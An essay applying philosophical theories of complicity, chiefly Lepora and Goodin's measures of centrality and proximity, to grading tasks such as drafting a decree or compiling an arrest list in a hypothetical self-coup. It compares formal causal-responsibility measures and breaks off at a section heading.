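# Grading how central and how close one task is within a plan to seize power

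## What it means to grade one task in a plan to seize power

Grading a task in a plan to seize power means judging how much the task contributes to the seizure and how much blame falls on whoever does it. The idea comes from the philosophy of complicity, which deals with people who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. A coup needs many such people, most of whom never give an order or carry a weapon. Much of what they do is office work that would look the same under an honest government.

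Suppose a president plans to suspend the legislature and arrest its leaders. This would be a self-coup, in which someone already in office seizes power by removing the legal limits on that office. The president's staff ask a justice ministry lawyer to draft an emergency decree, a researcher to compile a list of opposition officials, and a press officer to format a finished announcement as a press release. A caterer brings dinner to the president's inner circle, who are working late. The lawyer, the researcher and the press officer may each know the whole plan, half suspect it, or know nothing. Their tasks are also done for ordinary reasons. Governments draft emergency decrees for floods, newspapers and lobbyists keep lists of officials, and press officers format releases every day.

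The simplest verdict is that everyone who knowingly helped is guilty of the coup. English and American criminal law come close to this. Bazargan-Forward (2017) notes in *Complicity* that a British statute of 1861 and the US federal statute on aiding and abetting both make the helper punishable as a principal, as if the helper had committed the crime. Kaiserman (2021) gives examples of the results in *Against Accomplice Liability*. A person who holds a thief's baby while the thief empties the cash register is guilty of theft. Under an Alabama decision of 1925, a person who brings a bootlegger his midday meal, so that he can keep working, is guilty of making the liquor. Similar reasoning could make the caterer guilty of the coup.

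Judges can correct some of this at sentencing, but in England a murder conviction means a life sentence for both the killer and the most trivial helper. Kaiserman adds that the label matters as well as the punishment, and that something has gone wrong when the killer and the person who looked after the killer's dog during the killing are convicted of the same crime. The public seems to agree. In an English survey that Kaiserman cites, nearly 80% of people thought murder charges inappropriate for those who only help or encourage a killing.

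The opposite verdict blames only whoever gave the order. Its appeal is that this person is certainly guilty. But Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, a study of organisations in which many people contribute to every outcome, observes that a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. A president cannot suspend a legislature alone. Somebody writes the text, somebody supplies the names, and officers make the arrests. If only the order counts, all of these people escape blame, including some without whom the plan would have failed.

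### Lepora and Goodin's account

Lepora and Goodin (2013) make the fullest attempt to work out what lies between these two verdicts, in *On Complicity and Compromise*. Chiara Lepora was a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin was a philosopher at the Australian National University. The book starts from a question a young soldier asked Lepora after a medical information session in a poor, war-torn country. He wanted to know whether he should use condoms when he raped, and she said yes. Her answer might spare a woman an infection or an unwanted pregnancy, but it might also make Lepora complicit in rape.

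Two larger cases shaped the project. In the first, a state that practises torture asks doctors for help. Lepora and Millum (2011), in *The Tortured Patient*, imagine a surgeon who is asked to amputate a prisoner's limb as a punishment. If the surgeon refuses, an untrained official will do it without anaesthetic. *Grading Complicity in Rwandan Refugee Camps*, an article by Goodin and Lepora, examines the second case, as does a later chapter in the book. After the 1994 genocide, the forces that had carried it out took control of refugee camps outside Rwanda and used the refugees as human shields. Aid organisations that stayed had to work through those forces. For instance, the UN refugee agency asked for lists of food recipients, and the militia leaders who compiled the lists used them to divert the food.

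Almost everyone in the camps had helped the militias somehow. Lepora and Goodin see a further danger in simply calling them all complicit, because it can then seem that no one did anything especially wrong. In a plan to seize power, the lawyer who drafted the decree could use the same excuse, saying that the caterer was complicit too. Lepora and Goodin answer that complicity comes in degrees, and that one can say what the degrees depend on.

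The doctor and the aid worker each faced someone whose need gave them a reason to contribute, whereas a press officer formatting a release for a coup usually has no such reason. The book's tools for measuring a contribution work just as well for the press officer, but its case for excusing a contribution for the sake of a greater good will be weaker.

### Who counts as complicit

Before grading anything, Lepora and Goodin sort people by their relation to the "principal wrongdoing", their term for the wrong that others commit and the helper contributes to. In this report, that wrong is the seizure of power.

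*Co-principals* are partners in the wrong, and their acts are part of what makes it up. According to Lepora and Goodin's summary of their book (2017), each bears full responsibility for the outcome. In the self-coup, they include the president, the minister who signs the arrest orders and the officers who lock the chamber, because there would be no seizure without their acts.

*Complicit contributors* do something that helps, or could help, the co-principals commit the wrong, and they know this or should have known it. They need not want the coup to happen. The lawyer, the researcher and the press officer all belong here if they know or should know that they are helping, and so, at least in principle, does a caterer who knows what the meeting is for. The contribution has to be causal, but it need not be decisive. Courts have taken a similar view. In an 1894 American case that Kaiserman describes,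 the court convicted a man who stopped a telegram that would have warned a murder victim, although nobody could prove that the warning would have saved the victim's life.

*Non-contributors* may behave badly, but nothing they do helps to bring about the wrong. A party leader who hears of the arrests the next morning and shrugs is a non-contributor, provided that the coup is over and the shrug encourages nothing further. The same leader would have contributed by letting the president know a week earlier that the party would not object. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, quotes Lepora and Goodin's point that nobody can condone a wrong before it happens, but a person can announce in advance that they will condone it, and the announcement may help to cause the wrong.

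Whether someone is a co-principal or a contributor depends on their place in the plan, and the same physical task can fall in either category. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* (Reagle, 2018), a summary of the framework, classifies a getaway driver who belongs to a gang of bank robbers as a co-principal, along with the people holding the guns. A taxi driver whom the robbers recruit after the robbery, and who knowingly drives them away for a share of the money, is a collaborator, which is one kind of complicit contributor. Similarly, a lawyer in the president's inner circle who helps devise the coup and then writes the decree may be a co-principal, while a ministry lawyer who writes the same words on instruction is a contributor. Grading is mainly useful for contributors.

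The line between contributors and non-contributors is disputed. Lepora and Millum, writing two years before the book, held that someone can be complicit without helping at all, by sharing the wrongdoers' ends in a way that carries symbolic meaning. Their example is a man who joins a neo-Nazi party but does nothing to further its violence. Under the book's account, complicity requires at least a potential causal contribution, so his complicity would depend on whether his membership encouraged anyone. The disagreement matters less for a request to draft, compile or format something, because the helper is producing something the planners mean to use.

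### What the blame depends on

Lepora and Goodin make a complicit person's blame depend on four factors: how bad the principal wrongdoing is, how far the person is responsible for contributing to it, how large the contribution is, and how far the person shares the wrongdoers' purpose. They combine these factors in a formula.

The lawyer, the researcher and the press officer are all helping with the same coup, so the badness of the wrong cannot explain any difference between them, but it does affect how much blame each of them bears. Brock reports that Lepora and Goodin think a postman who simply delivered mail for the Nazis might still bear quite a lot of blame because the Holocaust was so great a wrong, even though his contribution was tiny and very unlikely to have been essential. Similarly, the press officer cannot escape blame merely by showing that formatting is a small job.

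The grade depends on how bad the wrong is, and the guilt of the person who commits it is a separate matter. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. A helper's grade can therefore exceed a co-principal's. If a frightened young officer makes an arrest at gunpoint, working from a list that an enthusiastic researcher volunteered, the researcher's grade may well be higher than the officer's.

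A helper's responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily and on what they knew, or should have known, about their contribution and the wrongness of what it served. Whether they share the plan's purpose is a separate question, since the researcher may know what the list is for and hate that purpose.

The three helpers are likely to differ most in the size of their contributions, which is also where intuition is least reliable. Size covers how much the plan depends on the task, how few chance events and free choices remain between the task and the seizure, and how hard the result is to undo. A task's name is little guide to any of this. Lepora and Millum compare two psychologists who each examine a prisoner and write up the medical record, knowing that the torturers will read it. One notes an anxiety disorder. The other notes an extreme fear of spiders, which lets the interrogators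 shut the prisoner in a box with insects. Both records are accurate and both psychologists did the same job, but the second gave the torturers much more help. Two tasks that are both called "compiling a list" can differ at least as much.

### Blame after the event, and the decision beforehand

A court, an employer or a commission of inquiry may use a task's grade after a coup to judge how much blame each helper deserves. A helper can also use the grade beforehand to decide whether to do the task.

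Lepora and Goodin assess an act by what the person could and should have expected when acting, not by how things turned out, because they hold that morality is meant to guide action. A standard that depended on the outcome would be no use to the lawyer, who has to answer the request today. They think later judgments of blame should also rest on what the helper could and should have foreseen at the time.

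Suppose the soldiers refuse to leave their barracks, the coup collapses by morning and nobody sends the press release. The press officer's grade stays the same, as it would have if the coup had succeeded. An inquiry may use evidence that surfaces afterwards, such as an email showing that the press officer had read the plan, because it bears on what the press officer knew at the time. But the inquiry may not raise or lower the grade because of what the soldiers did. Under the law of complicity, by contrast, a court cannot convict someone of aiding a crime unless somebody committed it, as Kaiserman points out, so prosecutors in a failed plot may have to turn to another charge, such as attempt.

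Grading a task before the outcome is known has drawbacks. Many people feel that someone who helped a successful coup has more to answer for than someone who helped a failed one, and this approach ignores that feeling. It also requires helpers to estimate how a plan might unfold, usually from a poor vantage point. In a 2013 review of the book, Hugo Slim called the resulting framework "a bit clunky" but expected it to be of real help to people in that position. That seems fair. The alternative is to grade the task after the outcome, when the decree is already in force.

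The question now arises for AI systems too, because a single model can draft the decree, compile the list and format the release, and it has to respond to each request before anything has happened. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes the AI company Anthropic's instruction that its model Claude refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. To follow that instruction, Claude has to work out which ordinary-looking tasks amount to help.

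Even a careful grade does not settle whether someone should do the task. Lepora and Goodin separate how blameworthy an act of complicity is from whether it was right on balance, which depends on the alternatives. Lepora and Millum use the case of Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the Nazi war effort and who saved more than 1,200 Jewish workers, as one where refusing all complicity would have been a mistake. A ministry lawyer might similarly reason that if someone is going to write the decree, it had better be someone who will put a thirty-day limit in it. That could be true, but a lawyer who wanted to keep the job would say the same thing, and the argument fails if a refusal would have held up the plan. A low grade does not make a task acceptable, either. If declining to format a press release would do the press officer very little harm, even a slight contribution to a coup can be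 reason enough to decline.

All of this assumes that the seizure is illegitimate. Lepora and Millum openly make the same kind of assumption. They take the torture in their cases to be wrong, and ask readers who think torture is sometimes justified to consider only the cases they would condemn. Grading cannot show whether a seizure is illegitimate. A decree drafted in good faith after an invasion, under a constitution that allows for it, may be as necessary to the government's lawful response as the president's decree is to the coup. Measuring only how much depends on the drafting would give both lawyers the same score.

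## Measuring how central a task is

The less the planners could do without a task, the more their plan depends on it. If the president can suspend the legislature only by decree, the coup depends heavily on drafting the decree. If soldiers would lock the chamber even without a legal document, the coup depends on the drafting much less. Lepora and Goodin call this centrality and define it precisely enough to calculate.

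### Routes and steps

The calculation starts from a map of the routes by which the plan could succeed. Each route consists of the steps that must all happen for the plan to succeed that way. Arresting the opposition's leaders is a step, and compiling the list of officials is a task that serves it. The map leaves out anything the planners do that no route depends on, including everyday activities such as eating dinner.

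Suppose the self-coup could succeed in three ways. In the first, the president issues the decree while police use the list to arrest the opposition's leaders before they can organise. In the second, the president issues the decree but leaves the leaders free, relying on a media blackout to stop them from reaching anyone. In the third, the army takes the building without legal cover. We can assign these routes made-up probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, though anyone grading a real task would have to estimate them.

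In chapter 4 of *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin define an act's centrality as the combined probability of the routes on which the act is necessary, divided by the combined probability of all the routes.

| Route | Probability | Drafting the decree | Compiling the list | Running the blackout | Formatting the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decree and arrests | 0.5 | necessary | necessary | no | no |
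| Decree and blackout | 0.3 | necessary | no | necessary | no |
| Force alone | 0.2 | no | no | no | no |
| **Centrality** | | **0.8** | **0.5** | **0.3** | **0** |

The scores add up to more than 1, which is fine, because one route can depend on several tasks.

Dividing by the total matters when the coup may well fail. If the plotters have only an even chance of succeeding, the three routes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and the decree's score is still 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. So the lawyer cannot lower the score by pointing out that the plot was probably hopeless. The ratio measures how much a successful coup would depend on the decree, not how likely the coup is to succeed.

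The probabilities also keep the score from depending on how someone draws the map. If we counted routes instead, the decree would score two out of three. Splitting the first route into "arrests by the police" and "arrests by the army" would raise that to three out of four, even though the plan hadn't changed. With probabilities, the split divides the first route's 0.5 into, for example, 0.3 and 0.2, and the decree's score stays at 0.8.

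A centrality of 0.8 means that the lawyer's refusal would make the coup at most 80% less likely. The actual reduction depends on how easily the planners can switch to another method, such as force, if they cannot get a decree.

### Acts that turn out to make no difference

Lepora and Goodin call an act "definitely essential" if it is part of the wrong itself or causally necessary on every route. The officers' locking of the chamber is part of the wrong, which makes them co-principals. For causal necessity, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin. Drafting the decree just misses being definitely essential, because the plan could also succeed by force alone. If the army refused to take part under any circumstances, the decree's centrality would rise to 1, the list's to 0.625 and the blackout's to 0.375.

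An act that is necessary on some routes but not all is "potentially essential". Lepora and Goodin's example is a back-up assassin, who fires only if the first assassin's gun jams. If the gun jams one time in ten and neither assassin ever misses, the back-up has a centrality of 0.1. The score is the same even if the first shot kills the victim and the back-up never fires, because it depends on what one could expect beforehand.

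They treat a firing squad the same way. Four marksmen fire, and their bullets hit the victim's heart at once. No single marksman made a difference, because the other three would have killed the victim anyway. But each was potentially essential, because the other three rifles might have jammed.

This does stop the marksmen from all escaping blame, but the ratio gives them very little of it. Suppose each rifle jams one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that a particular marksman's rifle is the only one to fire is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0009. The ratio then wrongly gives a marksman who shoots someone in the heart less than a hundredth of the score it gives the back-up assassin for waiting on a roof.

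Lepora and Goodin's argument about the Allied bombing of Dresden also applies to the marksmen. With hundreds of planes over the city, each pilot could say that the firestorm would have happened without him. Lepora and Goodin answer that the pilots' acts together were the firebombing, so the pilots did not merely help with it. In the same way, the marksmen's shots together make up the execution. But this argument works only for co-principals. If four researchers independently send the president's office the same list, none of them is carrying out the seizure, and the ratio for each of them is close to zero.

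Sometimes it helps to measure a task against a smaller wrong within the plan. Lepora and Goodin point out that in an ordinary bombing, each pilot's bombs usually kill some people whom no other bombs would have killed. A researcher who adds thirty names to a long arrest list may have no effect on whether the coup succeeds, but thirty more people go to prison. The researcher's work may be definitely essential to those arrests.

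### Describing the task, and the person who does it

The press officer's score of 0 depends on how the task is described. Formatting a finished announcement has a centrality of 0, because someone could read the unformatted text aloud. But the same half-hour of work could also be described as "helping to announce the seizure". A new regime has to tell people that it is in charge, so announcing the seizure may well be necessary on every route, including force alone. If so, the task would have a centrality of 1 under that second description.

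The sensible way to settle this is to ask what the work gave the planners that they did not already have. They had a finished text, and now they have the same text under a letterhead. If they had started with only a few notes, and the press officer had turned those into the words the president would read out, the higher score would be more accurate.

The same test applies when a helper describes the task too narrowly. A lawyer might say, "I only wrote clause four." If clause four suspends the legislature, the decree is useless without it, so the lawyer's centrality is still 0.8. Dividing a task into pieces lowers the score only for pieces the planners could have done without.

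A separate difficulty is that a step can be essential even when the person doing it is replaceable. The plan needs somebody to draft the decree, but the justice ministry employs plenty of lawyers. Suppose the plan depends on the drafting with a probability of 0.8, and the planners would have a three-in-four chance of finding another lawyer in time if this one refused. The probability that the coup depends on this lawyer is then 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2.

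The 0.2 is the relevant figure for a lawyer wondering whether refusing would do any good, but it is a poor basis for blame. If there were twenty willing lawyers in the building, each would score close to 0, including the one who wrote the decree. A president could then recruit only replaceable people and carry out a coup for which hardly any of the helpers deserved blame. It seems better to grade the contribution by the work's score of 0.8, and to use the 0.2 to judge what a refusal would achieve.

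### India in 1975

In the made-up map, the arrests and the blackout are alternatives. India's government used both in the Emergency of June 1975, which the Shah Commission later investigated. Late on 25 June, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed signed a proclamation of emergency on the advice of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, whose election a court had set aside about two weeks earlier. That night the authorities cut the electricity to many of Delhi's newspapers, and before dawn police with prepared lists were arresting opposition leaders.

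So the map has the right tasks but may connect them wrongly. If a coup needs the decree, the arrests and the blackout, the first two routes merge into one with a probability of 0.8, and each of the three tasks has a centrality of 0.8. The arrest list rises from 0.5 and the blackout from 0.3, only because "and" has replaced "or". Knowing what a government did doesn't help much either. Mrs Gandhi's government did all three, but nobody can rerun that night without the power cuts to see whether they were necessary.

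The arrests also depended less on the decree than the map shows. Indian police could already detain people without trial under a 1971 law. The proclamation mattered more afterward, when the government used its emergency powers to suspend the right to challenge a detention in court. A decree may therefore do more to prolong detention than to make arrests possible, and a map that covers only the first night will leave this out.

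### Other measures of the same thing

Computer scientists, game theorists and engineers have their own measures of how much an outcome depends on one of its parts. They are worth comparing with Lepora and Goodin's ratio because each captures something a little different. For simplicity, the example here omits the route that uses force, so the coup succeeds if the president has the decree and either the list or the blackout. In this example, the planners prepare all three.

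Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given act. If that number is k, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). The coup fails without the decree even if nothing else changes, so k is 0 and the decree scores 1. The list makes no difference as long as the blackout is there too. Removing the blackout is one change, and the outcome then depends on the list, so the list scores 1/2. The blackout scores 1/2 for the same reason. In their example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate had won by 6 to 5, each winning voter would have a responsibility of 1.

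This assumes that we know exactly what everyone did. For someone who has to act without knowing, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility that the person should expect to have. If the researcher thinks there is an even chance of a blackout, the list's responsibility is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, so the degree of blame is 3/4. In another of their examples, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

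Chockler and Halpern acknowledge their measure's limits and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. A person who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election gets the same score as each of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, and another adds 100, both get the same score for the collapse, although the first seems more responsible. Looking only at the smallest number of changes also loses information. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) objects that a measure of this kind can rank something that matters in a single small combination above something that matters in hundreds of slightly larger ones.

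The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for all the combinations. If the planners obtain the decree, the list and the blackout in a random order, and whichever item completes the plan gets full credit for the coup, an item's Shapley value is its average credit. The decree completes the plan in four of the six possible orders, those where it does not come first. In the other two, the second item completes the plan, which is the list once and the blackout once. The shares are therefore 2/3 for the decree and 1/6 each for the list and the blackout.

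*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) gives the general formula, which is a weighted average of how much an item adds to each group of other items that might already be in place. If there are n items in all, a group of s items has a weight of s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. The decree makes a difference when added to the list alone (1/6), the blackout alone (1/6) or the two together (1/3), and these weights again add up to 2/3. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes the result as a measure of a player's overall influence on the game. The same method can measure how much each input affected the output of a machine-learning model.

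Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, start with a test from legal theory, which counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary member of some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome. They then count the sets in which each act passes the test. The sets sufficient for the coup are the decree with the list, the decree with the blackout, and all three together. The decree is necessary to all three sets, the list only to the first, and the blackout only to the second, so the counts are 3, 1 and 1, and the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. This is a version of the Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

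Lawyers usually apply a stricter version of the test, which admits only sets with no spare members. That would exclude the set of all three and give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Braham and van Hees reject the stricter version because of cases like this one. Five voters all support a proposal, which needs the vote of either voter 1 or at least three of the other four to pass. The strict count gives voter 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although voter 1 could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees's own count gives voter 1 a share of 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. A coup could easily have this structure, with an army chief who can take the capital alone and four regional commanders who would have to combine. The strict count would be no use there, because it would rank the chief below each commander.

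Unlike these measures, Birnbaum importance, which engineers use to find a machine's weak points, accounts for the chance that a task fails. It is the probability that the system works if a given part works, minus the probability that the system works if that part fails. Suppose the decree has a 0.9 chance of doing its job, the list 0.7 and the blackout 0.6. If the decree works, the coup fails only if the list and the blackout both fail, so the decree's importance is 1 − (0.3 × 0.4), or 0.88. The list matters only if the decree works and the blackout fails, so its importance is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The blackout's importance is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27.

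| Measure | Decree | List | Blackout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lepora and Goodin's centrality, without the force route | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Braham and van Hees's share | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Every measure ranks the decree first. The list's score varies much more, from 1/6 to 0.625. Much of that gap arises because the Shapley value and Braham and van Hees's index divide a fixed total of 1, while the other measures do not.

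Blame should not be split as a fixed total, the way a bill can be. If a coup needs ten people and would fail without any one of them, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/10, while centrality gives each of them 1. A lawyer among the ten does not deserve less blame because the plan also needed nine other people. Braham and van Hees similarly say of their own index that a person with a partial share of the cause may still bear full responsibility. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whose orders would have prevailed, stays silent. The index gives each officer half, but Braham and van Hees think the senior officer is clearly more responsible.

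Birnbaum importance measures how much a plan's chance of success would rise if one part went from certain failure to certain success. Multiplying it by the part's actual chance of working gives the drop in the plan's chance of success if the planners have to do without that part. For the list, this is 0.36 × 0.7, or about 0.25, so the coup's chance of success falls from 79% with all three tasks done to 54% without the list. If nobody else could supply the list, a researcher deciding whether to refuse would probably learn more from those two percentages than from any of the scores in the table.

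This method also captures the size of a contribution, which Lepora and Goodin's ratio misses. They describe centrality as depending on both that size and the probability that the contribution proves essential, but their ratio includes only the probability. A task that makes a route easier without being necessary to it scores 0. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, distinguishes enabling harm from facilitating it. In the everyday sense of those words, the lawyer enables the coup on the routes that need a decree, while the press officer at most facilitates it. Centrality counts only enabling. If a professional-looking release convinced a few wavering officials and raised the coup's chance of success from 79% to 80%, the formatting would have contributed one percentage point, but its centrality would still be 0. A score of 0 therefore shows only that the planners could manage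 without the help, which may still have been useful to them.

Mellema is also stricter than Lepora and Goodin about blame. He holds that an accomplice must perform a contributing action, and that performing one is always blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin think a complicit person can be blameless, as when a bank teller opens the vault at gunpoint. On their view, a helper who had no choice bears no blame, even if the contribution has a centrality of 1.

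### Whether causes come in degrees

All of these measures assume that one contribution to an outcome can be larger than another. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true.

Even defenders of degrees of causation qualify the idea. Braham and van Hees agree that on any single test an act either is a cause or is not, and they get degrees by counting how often the act passes. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, describe Kaiserman's view that causes produce an effect together, so it makes no sense to call one more of a cause than another, though one can contribute more than another. Similarly, if Alice and Bob surround a tree, Alice does not surround it more than Bob does, but she can contribute more to the surrounding.

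In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein finds it plausible that people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to their causal contribution, but shows that this contribution is hard to determine. Two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same man. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, he is unusually hardy, and it takes both. The assassins do the same thing in each version. They can be said to contribute more in the first, because each did enough to kill him alone, or more in the second, because either could have saved him by not shooting. Bernstein thinks both answers are reasonable and sees no clear principle for choosing between them.

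She also argues that none of the leading theories of causation yields the kind of degrees that matter for blame. In one theory, a cause transfers energy or some other physical quantity to its effect. If a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician then breaks into the control system and presses the button, the scientist has supplied far more of the energy, but the politician is more to blame. Effort is a poor guide in a coup too, since the researcher may have worked on the list for three weeks while the president takes two seconds to sign the decree.

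In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio rejects degrees of causation altogether because of the conflict Bernstein describes. Her example is a bean dish flavoured with cilantro. The black beans make up most of the dish, so they come closer to being sufficient for it, but red beans would have done just as well. There is only a little cilantro, but nothing can replace it, so it comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio argues that the question of which contributed more overall has no sensible answer, and that causation only appears to come in degrees.

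The same conflict can arise in a coup. A brigade on the streets of the capital may bring the plotters most of the way to success, even if any of five brigades would have done. The official who must countersign the decree to make it valid does very little, but nobody else can do it. Centrality measures only necessity, so the official gets a high score and the brigade commander a low one. The commander's low score is less of a problem because the commander is probably a co-principal, and centrality is mainly for telling contributors apart. But some contributors will be like the beans, and the ratio will underrate them.

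Baron and colleagues add a more practical argument. Anyone who claims that one thing was more of a cause than another must have some underlying feature in mind, such as how necessary it was or how much damage it did. They propose to use that feature directly and drop the talk of degrees of causation. If one factory put more poison into the lake than another, that is reason enough to blame it more. Likewise, if one author of their own paper had the idea, another put in the most hours, and a third wrote most of the words, asking who caused the paper most would add nothing to those facts.

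Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that people do think of causation in degrees and that it helps them. Baron and colleagues had suggested that when people in experiments call something "somewhat" a cause, they may be unsure whether it was one. Illari and colleagues point to experiments in which participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause. In other experiments, people rated how much each team member caused the team's result. When one high score was enough to win a cooking contest and three members got one, participants rated each of them lower than a lone high scorer. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted such ratings closely. Illari and colleagues accept that different measures conflict, and see no reason why there should be only one right way to measure degrees.

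That is a good reply for scientists, who need a way to choose among a hundred causes of obesity. It is less useful for assigning blame, because Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

Centrality holds up fairly well in this dispute, because it is a ratio of probabilities that one can calculate without deciding whether causation has degrees. It is, in effect, one of the underlying features that Baron and colleagues would like people to use directly. Their argument threatens the contribution factor more, since this is the single figure in which Lepora and Goodin combine centrality with proximity, irreversibility and the rest. Baron and colleagues apply a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of merging several rankings into one can meet all of a handful of reasonable conditions.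 Two of these conditions are that if every separate ranking puts the decree above the list, the overall ranking should too, and that no single ranking should always prevail over the others.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which record only order. Someone with numerical scores can add them up after deciding how much a point on one scale is worth on another, but the total then depends on that decision, which they have to defend. It is hard to say how much extra centrality should make up for one more person between the decree and the arrests who could still refuse.

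## Measuring how close a task is to the seizure, and whether it can be undone

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin define a task's proximity as its place in the chain of events that leads to the wrong, not its physical location. They measure it by the "chance and choice nodes" that remain. A choice node is a point where somebody could still decide otherwise. For example, a drafted decree has no effect until the president signs it, and even then the cabinet could object or the army could stay in its barracks. A chance node is a point where luck could intervene, such as a power failure that keeps the announcement off the air.

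Physical distance and time are both poor guides to how close a task is to the seizure. A lawyer who drafts the decree in the room next to the president's may be further from the seizure than a police dispatcher across the country who passes on the order to make the arrests. A decree drafted six months early for a president who is certain to use it is closer to the seizure than one drafted the night before for a president who is wavering.

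Lepora and Goodin think a helper is less responsible when more nodes remain between the task and the wrong, because it is less certain that the task will lead to the wrong. They think this holds even if the plan could not succeed without the task.

### Multiplying the chances

For that reason, we could calculate proximity by estimating the chance that each remaining node turns out as the planners need, given that the earlier ones have, and multiplying those chances together. The figures here are again made up.

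| Task | What still has to happen | Proximity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting the decree | The president signs it (0.9), the cabinet and army accept it (0.8), officers enforce it (0.85) | about 0.6 |
| Compiling the list | The president orders the arrests (0.9), the police obey (0.9) | about 0.8 |
| Formatting the release | The president's office issues it (0.85), the public believes it (0.85) | about 0.7 |

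Each chain ends when the task's product has served its purpose in the seizure. The list's chain ends when the police make the arrests, because the arrests are part of the seizure.

Each chance assumes the earlier steps have happened. Ministers and generals are more likely to accept a decree the president has already signed than a draft, so the 0.8 is the chance of acceptance after the signature. Estimating each chance in isolation would usually make the helper look more remote than they were.

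Multiplying the probabilities also works better than counting the nodes. If ten clerks have to stamp the decree and each is 99% likely to do so, the product is still about 0.9. If one general has to agree and is as likely to refuse as to accept, it is 0.5. The planners therefore can't reduce anyone's blame much by adding signatures that nobody would withhold.

Proximity measures how likely the planners are to reach the point where they benefit from the work, not how much they need it, so the score rises as the plan advances. The decree's score starts at 0.61, rises to 0.68 once the president has signed it, and reaches 0.85 once the cabinet and the army have accepted it. A second lawyer who corrects a typing error in the signed decree is therefore closer to the seizure than the lawyer who wrote it, although the correction may not matter. Formatting the release also scores higher than drafting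 the decree, despite having a centrality of 0.

Unlike centrality, proximity falls if the plot was probably hopeless and it was reasonable to think so when the lawyer did the work.

### Whether a free choice differs from bad luck

Lepora and Goodin put chance and choice in the same list. Many lawyers think a free choice by another person does more than make the harm less likely. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré on a principle of English and American law. If a second person freely and knowingly intervenes, intending the harm or recklessly risking it, the first person normally escapes criminal responsibility, unless the two were acting in concert. The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish thought this reflected an "ingrained view of the world", but found its origin "a bit mysterious".

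Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that another person's free choice makes no difference in itself. He compares two cases. In one, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, knowing that he has a 0.8 chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved. He knows there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed, and he wants this to happen. Omar freely kills Mouzone. Blomberg thinks Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases, and that Omar is also fully to blame in the second.

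Multiplying the chances gives the same answer, since Stringer's proximity is 0.8 whether he fires the gun himself or the shooting depends on Omar's decision. But Stringer intends the death, whereas many helpers in a coup will only be reckless or negligent in bringing about someone else's wrongdoing. Blomberg thinks such people are less than fully to blame. Their blame is reduced because of what they knew and wanted, and it would be reduced however short the chain was.

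Bazargan-Forward has a different worry about the multiplication. The person further back usually imposes the smaller risk, because theirs is the later person's risk multiplied by the chance that the later person acts at all. He gives a counterexample that fits the arrest list. Suppose the list has a 95% chance of going to a competent police chief, who would have a 95% chance of making the arrests, and a 5% chance of going to an incompetent one, who would have a 5% chance. The researcher who hands over the list creates a risk of about 90%. If the incompetent chief gets it, his attempt carries a risk of only 5%, yet many people would still say that he acted worse than the researcher.

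Bazargan-Forward argues that the explanation is partly probability and partly that the later person wrongs the earlier one. If a careless employee leaves the keys in a bulldozer and a vandal takes it for a joyride, the vandal wrongs the owners of whatever the bulldozer hits, and also wrongs the employee by making the employee answerable for the damage. Similarly, a president who misuses a list that a careless researcher compiled for a newspaper wrongs the researcher as well as the people on the list. That makes the president's conduct worse but doesn't make the researcher's any better, so it is no reason to judge the researcher more leniently than the probability of misuse already warrants.

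### The servant and the ladder

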